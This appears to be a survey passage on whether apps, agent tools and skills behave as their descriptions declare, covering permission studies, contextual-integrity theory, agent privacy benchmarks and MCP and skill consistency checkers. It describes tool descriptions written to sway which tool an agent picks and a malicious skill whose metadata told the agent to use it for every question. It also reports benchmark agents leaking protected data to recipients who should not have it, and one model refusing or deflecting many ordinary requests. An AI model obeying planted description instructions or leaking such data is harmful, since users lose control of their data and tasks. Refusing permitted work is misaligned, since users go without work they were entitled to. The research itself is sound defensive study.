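In four of the apps they tested, Enck and colleagues observed a component from the analytics company Flurry register for location updates, receive them and then send a report to Flurry's server. PiOS found code from the advertising company AdMob in 538 apps. Each request to AdMob's servers included the IDs of the phone and the app, so AdMob could learn which of those apps a phone's owner used. No single app's developer could have compiled such a list. Egele and colleagues suggested that Apple give each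 app a different ID for the same phone, which would have prevented AdMob from compiling one.

Libraries also distort the measurement of over-privilege. Stowaway examines all the code in an app, including its libraries. If an advertising library is the only part of a puzzle game that reads the location, Stowaway counts the permission as used and does not flag it. The 36% rate is therefore a poor measure of how many apps had permissions that their advertised purpose did not require. That share could be much higher, and a tool that compares only an app's code and manifest cannot estimate it.

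Some libraries even got around the permission system. For *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon and colleagues ran tens of thousands of Android apps, recorded their traffic and looked for data that an app had no permission to read. They found that libraries from Baidu and Salmonads passed the phone's unique ID between apps through shared storage. In an app with permission to read the ID, the library saved it to a file, which copies of the library in apps without that permission could then read. These apps exceeded the permissions they had been granted, which the earlier studies had not been designed to detect.

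An app's developer may know little about how the library behaves, so a false declaration can be an honest mistake.

### Store descriptions

An analyst needs a statement of an app's purpose to judge whether a use of data fits it. The obvious candidate is the app store description. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that searches the description for a sentence that would explain a given permission.

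A keyword search does this badly because the word "contact" appears both in sentences about the address book and in invitations to contact the developer. WHYPER instead analyzes the grammar of each sentence to find actions and the things they apply to. It compares these with a network of related terms that the researchers derived from Android's technical documentation. The network for the address book contains items such as email addresses and phone numbers, along with the actions an app can perform on them. WHYPER can therefore connect a sentence about sharing yoga exercises with friends by email to the permission to read contacts, although the sentence never mentions contacts.

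The researchers tested WHYPER on the descriptions of 581 apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. They read all 9,953 sentences and marked 763 as explaining a permission. On average across the three permissions, 82.8% of the sentences WHYPER selected were correct, and it found 81.5% of the sentences the researchers had marked. A keyword search found about as many, but its selections were correct only about half as often.

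Some of the errors show how much background knowledge the task requires. WHYPER missed a sentence telling users to blow into the microphone to put out a virtual candle, because Android's documentation does not connect blowing with recording. It wrongly accepted a sentence about turning existing recordings into ringtones, which needs no microphone. Wrongly accepting a sentence is worse for users than missing one, because it makes a permission look justified when it isn't.

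AutoCog, which Qu and colleagues published in 2014, analyzed tens of thousands of apps from the store to learn which phrases tend to occur in the descriptions of apps that request a particular permission. It learned, for example, that apps offering to scan barcodes tend to request the camera. Across eleven permissions, its judgments matched those of human readers more closely than WHYPER's did. When it judged that a description explained a permission, it was correct 92.6% of the time, and it found 92.0% of the permissions that descriptions explained.

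The AutoCog paper then applied the tool to 45,811 apps and found that descriptions generally explained permissions poorly. Only about 9% of the apps had descriptions that accounted for every permission the tool examined. The readers who judged descriptions for the evaluation also had difficulty. They could infer the need for precise location from only 41% of the descriptions they checked for that permission, and the need to read the call log from 6%.

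These figures are far worse than Stowaway's, but they measure omissions from app descriptions rather than deception. Developers write descriptions to attract users, and few would mention access to the call log. Pandita and colleagues state that WHYPER is not meant to detect lies. Both tools compare a text with a list of permissions and never examine the code, so a voice recorder that secretly listens to the phone's owner would pass because its description explains why it needs the microphone.

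CHABADA, a 2014 system by Gorla and colleagues, compared apps' descriptions with their code. It grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics of their descriptions, then looked for apps that used sensitive operations unusual for their group. A weather app that sends text messages would stand out because other weather apps do not. In a test on previously unseen malicious apps, CHABADA flagged 56%. But the comparison treats common behavior as normal, so if most apps in a group send the user's location to advertisers, an app that does the same does not stand out.

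*Enhancing Description To Behavior Fidelity* (2018) extends the comparison to privacy policies as well as code, because a policy may disclose what a description leaves out. Du, Pan and colleagues point out that methods that judge an app as a whole can determine whether it should have access to some private information, but not whether a particular access is justified in its context. A weather app's description justifies reading the location, but not necessarily every transmission of it. The list of permissions looks the same whether the app sends the location to a forecast server or to an advertiser. Despite these limits, Wen (2026) adapts the approach to agent skills in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*.

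### Privacy labels

The app stores eventually asked developers to declare their use of data in a fixed format. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with its "Data safety" section. In both, the developer selects the types of data the app collects and the purposes, such as advertising or making the app work. This goes further than a purpose string, which explains a single request, and gives researchers specific claims to test.

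In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues compared the privacy labels on Apple's App Store with the data that apps sent. They put known data on test iPhones, opened 1,687 apps from the German store, and searched the apps' traffic for that data and for connections to known trackers. At least 276 of the apps, or 16%, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true rate of false labels is likely higher, because the researchers did not touch the apps after opening them and so could not see what an app sends when a user logs in or taps a button. The result also indicates that Apple was not verifying the labels when it approved apps.

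Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, compared Google's forms for 40 of the most popular apps with the apps' own privacy policies. In a 2023 report, it found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while the form covers a single app. The objection has some force. Mozilla also did not observe the apps, so it could not show which of the two documents was wrong. Its larger figure is therefore weaker evidence about behavior than the 16% that Koch and colleagues found.

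The forms also allow statements that are accurate but misleading. Google, for example, does not require developers to report a data transfer as "sharing" if the company receiving the data processes it on their behalf. A user who reads that an app shares no data may not expect that exception.

### Permission requests since 2019

Android has changed a good deal since Stowaway. In 2011, apps could use reflection to call parts of the system that Google had not intended for them. Android began restricting these calls in version 9, according to *Measuring and Characterizing Miscompliance* (2024).

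*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023, all still available on Google Play at the time of the study. Each app was checked with VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs, and classed as malicious if at least one program flagged it, which gave 563 malicious apps and 4,465 benign ones. Over the five years, the malicious apps requested fewer permissions and the benign apps requested more.

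Alkinoon and colleagues conclude that makers of malicious apps have been requesting fewer permissions to avoid detection, while other developers have been adding features. The trend fits that account, but motives cannot be determined from permission counts. The classification is also uncertain, because apps were checked with more than 70 antivirus programs and a single false alarm was enough to class a harmless app as malicious. The sample also excluded apps that Google had already removed from its store. The "malicious" group may therefore consist largely of mild or doubtful cases.

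The study counts the permissions that apps request but does not test whether the apps use them, so it cannot show whether the share of over-privileged apps has risen or fallen since 2011. It does give a reason to doubt that a longer manifest means a more dangerous app. An app that requests only Internet access and location can send its users' locations to advertisers, as fifteen apps in the TaintDroid study did.

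## What does contextual integrity add to permissions?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that explains why it matters whether a weather app sends the user's location to a forecast server or to an advertiser. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed the theory. Under it, a flow of personal information from one party to another is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship.

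### The five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed contextual integrity because older accounts of privacy did not deal satisfactorily with surveillance in public. The theory requires anyone who gathers or passes on information to do so in a way that suits the context and follows its norms of distribution. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a physician may tell another doctor about a patient's symptoms to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name.

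Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes these norms with five parameters:

- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** the party that passes it on.
- **Recipient:** the party that gets it.
- **Information type:** for example, a diagnosis or a salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality.

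Nobody can judge an information flow without knowing all five parameters. According to Nissenbaum, for example, a street camera changes the transmission principle, although its defenders may argue that any passer-by could see the people it films. The flow used to be reciprocal because people on the street could see who was looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching through a camera.

The theory does not favor secrecy by default. Building owners expect tenants to provide details of their finances, and because that flow is appropriate, tenants give up no privacy by providing them. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea behind "notice and choice", that a company respects privacy if it informs people and lets them refuse. Permission prompts rest on much the same idea. Under contextual integrity, consent is one possible transmission principle, but it does not make every flow appropriate, and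 many appropriate flows need no prompt.

### One flow, changed twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a pharmacy receipt to their health insurer for reimbursement. This is an ordinary, appropriate flow of information. The subject is the user, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the insurer, and the information type is a receipt that names a drug. The transmission principle is confidentiality, so the insurer may not pass the receipt on.

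If the agent instead sends the receipt to the user's employer, also in confidence, only the recipient has changed. The flow is now inappropriate because the employer learns about an illness that is none of its business.

If the insurer is again the recipient but may sell the receipt to marketing companies, only the transmission principle has changed. This flow is also inappropriate, even though the right company received the right document.

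An agent with permission to read the receipts folder and send email can send the receipts to an insurer that may not sell them on, to the same insurer when it may, or to the user's employer. A rule that lists approved addresses would stop the email to the employer, but it would not stop the email to the insurer that may sell the receipts, because that email is identical to the appropriate one. Even a complete record of the agent's behavior would be the same in both cases, since the difference lies in what the insurer may do afterwards. Contextual integrity thus divides one permitted operation into many possible flows, and the system that grants the permission cannot detect some of the differences between them.

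### Writing norms in logic

A computer can check such norms only if someone states them precisely. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum et al., 2006) expresses parts of the theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the model works. People act in roles, such as doctor or patient, and send one another messages containing information about a subject. Their actions form a trace, a sequence that also records who holds which role and who knows what at each point. A positive norm allows a flow if some condition holds. A negative norm allows it *only* if some condition holds. A flow complies if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms (P) that apply to it and all of the negative ones (N):

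allowed = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, contains both kinds. A hospital may disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It needs the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes, apart from a few exceptions, which is a negative norm. A hospital that sends such notes to another clinic for treatment satisfies the positive norm but still breaks the law if the patient has not authorized it. Leaving out the exceptions, the negative norm has this form, where "once" means "at some earlier time":

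always (the hospital sends a patient's psychotherapy notes → once (the patient authorized it))

Ordinary access rules depend mainly on who is asking and for what. The norms that Barth and colleagues formalized also depend on whom the information is about and on past and future events. For example, a hospital may list an unconscious patient in its directory but must offer the patient a chance to opt out once this is practicable. No program can determine at the moment of disclosure whether the hospital will do so. A program also cannot easily establish that a disclosure was "for treatment". Datta and colleagues therefore check logs afterwards, with an algorithm that marks each condition as true, false or unknown and leaves the unknown ones for a later check or a human auditor. They applied this method to the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule.

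Contextual integrity also requires someone to supply the norms. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Conductor* that HIPAA may restrict access to a patient's record without specifying which nurse in a clinic may open it. They tested whether language models could write such rules for 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a clinic. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78–86% of the documents, but the worst model matched the list of roles allowed to receive a document in only 23% of cases.

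The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so some of these mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But when they gave a model the same documents and request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from run to run, depending on the model. This is a problem whichever answers are right. The models were better at recognizing what a document contained than at deciding who should have it.

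### What phone users expected

Wijesekera and colleagues used contextual integrity to study Android permissions. They modified Android to log every request for data or functions protected by permissions, and 36 people used the modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones also occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and learned what the app had accessed at that moment. They rated how much they had expected this access and said whether they would have blocked it.

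The phones logged 27 million requests, over 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Android's GPS icon, which was supposed to tell users when an app was locating them, appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. Participants wanted to block 149 of the 423 requests they saw with screenshots, or 35%. For about half of those 149, they thought the app did not need the data for what it did. For example, one participant did not know why an alarm clock needed their location. For about a third, they considered the data too sensitive.

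Participants wanted to block 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, but 43% of requests from apps running invisibly in the background. The requests they would have allowed were also more expected, averaging 3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 for those they would have blocked. A permission stays the same whether or not the user is looking at the app, so a single answer given in advance could not reflect these differences.

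Asking users every time would not have worked either, because apps requested the sensitive permissions 213 times per hour per person, and so many prompts would have led to habituation. Wijesekera and colleagues instead tried to predict what each person would want. For requests made while the screen was on, the best statistical model used the user's identity, the app's name and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission did not improve it. Given one request that a user would block and one that they would allow, a classifier built on this model ranked the two correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For requests made with the screen off, the figure was 80%. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same people, so these results do not show how well the classifiers would work for a new user.

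*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a 2017 follow-up by many of the same researchers, studied 131 people. Its classifier learned from each user's past decisions and behavior, and prompted the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, and its error rate was about a quarter of that of a system that prompts only on first use. This is good evidence that context helps predict what people want.

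Nissenbaum's norms are not quite the same as what individual people want, though. Wijesekera and colleagues treated a flow as appropriate if the individual user judged it so, and they acknowledge that participants may have been wrong about what an app needed. Their log also recorded the circumstances in which the app obtained the data but not who received it afterward, so they could not use it to tell whether the data went to the forecast server or the advertiser.

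### Testing agents with AgentCIBench

An agent often decides during a task what to send and to whom, so researchers can test it on whole information flows. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, built AgentCIBench for agents that work across a user's personal apps. Each scenario specifies a request, a recipient and the contents of apps such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. It also lists items the agent must share and items it must not. The agent can see both kinds, and nobody is trying to trick it. If its message contains even one forbidden item, the scenario counts as a leak.

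The scenarios target three mistakes, each of which Goel and Gurevych connect to one parameter of the theory:

- **Visual co-location (information type).** Forbidden items sit next to the ones the task needs, such as neighboring calendar entries, and the agent includes them.
- **Task-ambiguity overshare (transmission principle).** The request is vague, for example to summarize a list, and the agent sends everything.
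- **Recipient misalignment (recipient).** The agent sends something that would suit one person to another whom it does not suit.

The link to the transmission principle is loose because a vague request is not a condition such as confidentiality. The benchmark has no case like the insurer's, where only the recipient's later use of the information is at issue.

Fifteen agents each faced 117 scenarios and leaked information in 67.9% of them on average. Agents that did the task well could still leak often. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything it was supposed to in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything it was supposed to in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, partly because it refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests. Among the scenarios it did attempt, its leakage rate was 0.188 / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%.

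Goel and Gurevych recommend using these rates only to compare agents with one another. The rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the search program that generated variations on 28 everyday requests favored scenarios in which other agents had completed the task and leaked.

In the main test, agents received the contents of the apps as text and wrote a single reply. The researchers also had two Claude models operate the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Many runs ended before the agent had sent anything. Among the runs where it did send something, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but agents also leaked when they operated the apps themselves.

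In one run, the user said Nora had asked for a status update and told the agent to send her the remaining items on the to-do list. Opus 4.7 sent all twelve items, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak because a status update is about work. But someone reading the instruction literally could say the user had asked for all twelve. The test depends on norms the user never stated, and reasonable people may disagree about some of them.

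Instructing three models to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing cut their average leakage on attempted scenarios from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised task completion from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed sensitive material from finished messages without knowing the task also reduced leakage, but it cut completion to 22.5% because it deleted things the recipient needed. This supports contextual integrity's central claim that nobody can tell whether information is private from its content alone.

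### AgentCIScope and the source of the norms

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to give the norms a firmer basis in AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has a "contract" that lists the people involved, the information the agent may use, and the protected information and who must not receive it. The agent never sees the contract. Afterwards, a language model compares the record of the agent's actions with the contract.

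Information counts as protected only if it passes three checks. It must belong to one of 39 types, such as diagnoses or salaries. A language model must judge it private in that situation when playing each of three people, whose attitudes to privacy range from strict to relaxed. The flow of information must also conflict with the text of a privacy law or regulation.

In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager about the candidates for a job. The agent learns from a background check note that one applicant disclosed a misdemeanor from 2017. The manager is allowed to know about the applicant's experience and interview stage, but not about the note. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included it in the email.

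The coordinator makes this mistake more likely by asking for the source's own wording on anything that affects where a candidate stands, which arguably includes a pending background check. Guo and colleagues reworded ordinary requests to encourage agents to be thorough, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. So their results, like those from AgentCIBench, are better for comparing agents than for estimating everyday risk.

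The researchers tested 12 agents, each combining one of eight models with one of four frameworks (the programs that run a model as an agent). All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, another framework, so leakage does not depend on the model alone. Some leaks appeared only on repeated attempts. Over five attempts at each task, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than on the first attempt.

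The agents leaked some kinds of information much more often than others. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. One explanation is that agents recognize types of information that are sensitive almost everywhere but give too little weight to who receives them. This would fit the results of Thornton and colleagues, whose models judged sensitivity more accurately than access.

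The norms for ordinary information may also be less certain. A human annotator who reviewed 157 protected items agreed with 94.3% of the classifications, but one of the disagreements concerned guests' preferences, which the annotator thought hotel staff could reasonably receive. Because agreement was so high, disputed norms are unlikely to account for most of the leaks.

### Actions that are not flows

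Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and much of what agents do falls outside this definition. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare air fares, but it buys a ticket. The airline receives the user's name and card number, as it would from any customer, and that flow may be appropriate. The user objects that the agent spent their money. If the agent deletes a folder, it may not pass information to anyone.

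Reading a file is a borderline case for contextual integrity. If the receipt script opens the files for the other eleven months on the user's own computer and discards what it reads, no other party learns anything. But if the agent reads those files with a model that runs on another company's servers, that company receives their contents, so the theory applies.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, propose extending contextual integrity to actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever it affects. The information type then includes the kind of action, and the transmission principle becomes the authority that the user delegated. This is a useful checklist because it makes an analyst consider who asked for an action and whose interests it affects. But whether the agent was allowed to delete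 the folder or buy the ticket depends almost entirely on what the user delegated, and norms of information flow do not settle that. Settling it requires a separate account of authorization, such as Zhou and Zhang's concept of a grant. An agent can also be misled about the context, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue.

Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to information that nobody sent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that an agent could infer that a user has poor eyesight if the user often asks it to read messages aloud. Nissenbaum acknowledges a related gap in the theory. Raw data such as mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning by themselves, so no norm covers them, even though a company can derive meaningful information from them.

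### Whether agents blur contexts too much

Jenkins and colleagues report on a March 2026 workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of agents. Some thought researchers should discard contextual integrity because agents do not yet operate in a setting with well-defined norms. An agent can turn one instruction into actions on several services, each with its own context, and may also change the norms of the contexts it takes part in. For example, an agent might give a user's address to a restaurant, fail to get a table and try another. The first restaurant still has the address, and people have few settled expectations about what should happen to it.

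Other participants replied that the basic idea remains sound and only its application must change. Nissenbaum's definition of a context supports them, because it consists of roles, activities and purposes, not a place or a piece of software. An agent that can open both a user's work email and their medical records therefore does not merge the contexts of work and healthcare. As before agents existed, the engineering manager has no claim to the applicant's background check.

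The theory also has a procedure for new practices. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian summarize it, people should compare the new practice with the established norm by considering the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

The reply is convincing when an agent carries information between people whose roles are familiar, but less so when the agent or the company running it becomes a party to the flow. Few people have settled views on what an agent may remember from one task and use in another, or on what one person's agent may tell someone else's. The benchmarks do not help much, because AgentCIScope kept only flows that three simulated people with very different attitudes all considered private. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that researchers need new theory about how agents shape the contexts they act in, whether or not that theory is still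 based on contextual integrity.

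## Do agent tools and skills do what their descriptions say?

When an agent picks a tool, it usually has only the developer's own description to go on. A phone user choosing an app can also read reviews and, if in doubt, ask around or hold off. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, point out that a model choosing among MCP tools never sees their code, so it cannot check a description before relying on it. An agent that believes a false description calls the tool, perhaps in the middle of a task that nobody is watching.

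The wording of a tool's description can by itself determine whether an agent uses the tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. In each pair, they added a sentence to one description calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of test cases and the original in 10.5%. When several such edits were combined, the edited tool was used more than 11 times as often as the original. Newer models may be harder to sway, but they still choose tools based on their descriptions.

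Models also choose tools more often when their descriptions are clear and complete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, took ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one server's description in each group to make it accurate, complete and concise. The small model gpt-4o-mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This rewards honest developers who write well, but the model could not check whether the new descriptions were true, so an equally polished false description would presumably have done as well.

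A skill's description can contain instructions for the agent, unlike an app store description, which could mislead readers but not operate their phones. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) found a skill that was described as a connection to a messaging service. Its metadata included an instruction to use the skill for every question the user asked, and other instructions sent each exchange through a background script.

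### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues define description-code inconsistency with two comparisons. The first is between the function that a tool's description conveys, Φ_claim, and the function its code performs, Φ_act. The second is between the effects on the tool's surroundings that the description discloses, Ψ_claim, and the effects that the code produces, Ψ_act. Such effects include changing files and sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

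Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A tool's functions must match its description exactly, but its effects only have to stay within what the description discloses. A tool therefore passes the effects test if its description warns of an upload that never happens, but fails if it makes an upload the description doesn't mention.

Shi and colleagues divide these two kinds of mismatch into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on a tool for finding files.

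| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
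| Change of state | Search local files by name | First gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

In the receipt example's notation, undeclared functions and effects belong to P − D, what the code could do but the description leaves out, and overclaimed functions belong to D − P, what the description claims but the code could not do.

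The subtypes overlap. A tool that also searches cloud storage has to send the search term there, so the first and last rows of the table both involve sending data out. The ambiguous case fits the definition loosely, because there is no single claimed function to compare with the code.

### How DCIChecker compares text with code

WHYPER and AutoCog compared app descriptions with lists of permissions. Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to compare tool descriptions with the code itself, without running it. The program works as follows:

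1. It finds the tools in a server's source code and extracts the name, argument schema and description of each.
2. It gathers the code behind each tool. This includes the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code agree and, if they do not, which subtype applies.
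4. It asks the same model, in a separate prompt, whether they conflict.
5. If both answers give the same label, it accepts that label. Otherwise it shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

The procedure asks a model both whether a description and its code agree and whether they conflict, because models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. The researchers tested this on 400 real pairs of description and code that they had checked by hand. When they asked only whether the two agreed, the model found 47% of the inconsistencies. When they asked only whether the two conflicted, it found all of them, but 21% of its reports were wrong. The full procedure found 97.5% of the inconsistencies, and 96.0% of its reports were correct. It needed the final decision for 153 of the 400 pairs.

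Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It found 1,907 tools (9.93%) that were inconsistent with their descriptions. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the rate among tools with one was 11.2%. While 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases. A user could therefore avoid most of the inconsistent tools by avoiding a fairly small number of careless developers.

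The true rate is probably a little higher, because the test sample overstates the share of inconsistencies that DCIChecker catches. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 pairs in the sample and passed the other half, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight out of nine. Of the 200 pairs it passed in the sample, it was wrong about 5, or 2.5%. At that rate, it missed about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed in the full collection. It would then have caught roughly 83% of the inconsistencies, not 97.5%, and about 11.5% of all the tools would be inconsistent. This correction is rough because it rests on five errors.

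Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of all cases. One overclaimed function was a safeguard. A tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. An agent that relied on the description would have no reason to ask the user itself. In another case, a tool described as converting PDF files on the user's computer uploaded them to an outside service.

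Neither case proves bad faith. Developers change code without updating the description, or describe a feature they plan to add. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "Code-First, Description-Last" in their study of 10,831 MCP servers. They used a language model to sort the flaws into 18 kinds, so their counts are approximate. They found 931 servers with behavior missing from the description, 572 with described behavior missing from the code, and 773 with unmentioned side effects. A larger number, 3,449, had a description that gave the wrong meaning for an argument.

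### How SkillConsist compares declared and implemented behavior

Skills are harder to check than MCP tools because a single file can hold both the declaration and the implementation. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of an instruction to run a synchronization script and upload the result, which is written in ordinary prose but counts as implementation because the agent will carry it out. A sample command in the documentation looks like code but is part of the declaration, since it tells the reader which options the skill supports. The declaration and implementation also differ in detail, as a feature declared in one sentence may take several connected steps to carry out.

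Meng and colleagues' system, also called SkillConsist, handles this in four stages:

1. A language model turns the skill's files into short records. Each one gives a condition, the object affected, the effect and the place in the files where it appears. The model assigns each record to the declaration, the implementation or both. Static analysis and controlled test runs add more records of the implementation.
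2. The system builds one graph for the declaration and one for the implementation. The records are the nodes of these graphs, and a link joins two records if, for example, the result of one is the input of the other.
3. For each declared behavior, the system looks for a matching record in the implementation graph. It then follows the links and adds further records until the group covers every condition, input and result in the declaration. It repeats the search in the other direction, from implementation to declaration.
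4. It compares the matched groups. Matched behaviors that contradict each other are a conflict. A declared behavior without a match is unimplemented, and an implemented behavior without a match is undeclared.

If the documentation for an export command gives json as the default format, but the code sets the default to csv and uses it, SkillConsist reports a conflict. If it cannot establish which default takes effect, it records the answer as unknown and reports nothing. It reports that something in the documentation or the code has no counterpart in the other only after searching everything relevant there. When the researchers removed this search requirement, findings rose from 858 to 5,792, and false findings rose from 278 to 5,039.

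The researchers tested SkillConsist on 633 skills that two reviewers had examined independently. The set included the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public registry, and 133 from a collection built to study attacks through skill files. The reviewers found 319 inconsistent skills. SkillConsist identified 89% of them, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. It located only 58% of the 442 individual inconsistencies the reviewers had marked, and about a third of its findings were wrong. It is therefore more reliable for choosing which skills to review than for identifying what to fix.

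Of the 442 inconsistencies, 218 were unimplemented promises, 183 were conflicts and 41 were undeclared behaviors. The developers of these skills promised something the skill did not do about five times as often as they failed to mention something it did.

Mismatches can also help identify malicious skills. Of the 133 skills from the attack collection, 84 were malicious. An existing detector caught half of these, and adding SkillConsist's medium- and high-risk findings raised that to 63% with hardly any loss of precision.

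### Why the estimates range from 9% to 80%

The reviewers in Meng and colleagues' study found a mismatch in 259 of the 500 ClawHub skills, or 52%. Other studies report rates from 9% to 80%, largely because they differ in what they count as declaration and what they count as behavior.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate of inconsistency. Two of the researchers independently read the documentation and code of 4,556 skills, all of which included scripts. They treated a skill's entire main file, including its instructions, as its description, and counted only undeclared behavior that matters for security, such as using a password or running a system command. By this standard, 428 skills (9.4%) were inconsistent. In a further 24.3%, the code was only more specific than the description. For example, a script might save its report under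 a file name that the description did not give.

Wu, Li and Liu, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report the highest rate of deviation, 80.0% of 49,943 skills in the OpenClaw registry. They treated a skill's metadata, including its short description, as its declaration, and its instructions as part of its behavior. A skill that openly instructs the agent to read a file can therefore count as deviating if its metadata do not mention file access. They also counted it as a deviation when a skill declared a capability but never used it. Their classifier, which combines rules with a language model, attributed 81.1% of the deviations it labeled to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. This split is less certain than the count of deviations because a skill's files are poor evidence of its developer's motives.

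These definitions affect which skills a tool catches as well as how many. A checker by He and colleagues looks for undeclared security-relevant behavior. It shares the name SkillScope with the separate system that measures over-privileged actions. When Meng and colleagues ran an adapted version of the checker on the ClawHub skills, it caught only 2 of the 259 inconsistent ones. Most of those skills had broken promises or contradictions rather than undeclared behavior.

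A description can also match the code but leave out information that readers need. Wen searched the main files of 878 cybersecurity skills for wording that would help a person judge what a skill does. Only 51.4% had any wording about the skill's limits, and 19.0% had an example of its use. Wen did not test whether people understood the files, but someone choosing between two such skills would often have little to compare.

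### Whether mismatches make agents fail

An inconsistency that a checker finds in a file may never affect a user, because the agent might not reach the faulty part, or might notice the problem and work around it. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens.

An initial audit of 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from a benchmark, found 1,182 inconsistencies that were confirmed by hand. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one. The audit defined inconsistency broadly, and only 434 were mismatches between documentation and code. The others were contradictions between documents or false assumptions about the computer the skill runs on, such as a requirement for the wrong version of a program.

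The researchers then chose 49 inconsistencies from the GitHub skills and built a task around each. For each task, they wrote a realistic request whose most direct solution used the faulty part of the skill, and a program to check the result. They made a copy of the skill with only that fault repaired. Three models each attempted every task three times with the original skill, three times with the repaired copy and three times with no skill. Pairing each original-skill run with a repaired-skill run gives 441 pairs (49 tasks × 3 models × 3 attempts).

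| Model | Score, no skill | Score, original skill | Score, repaired skill | Followed the fault into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

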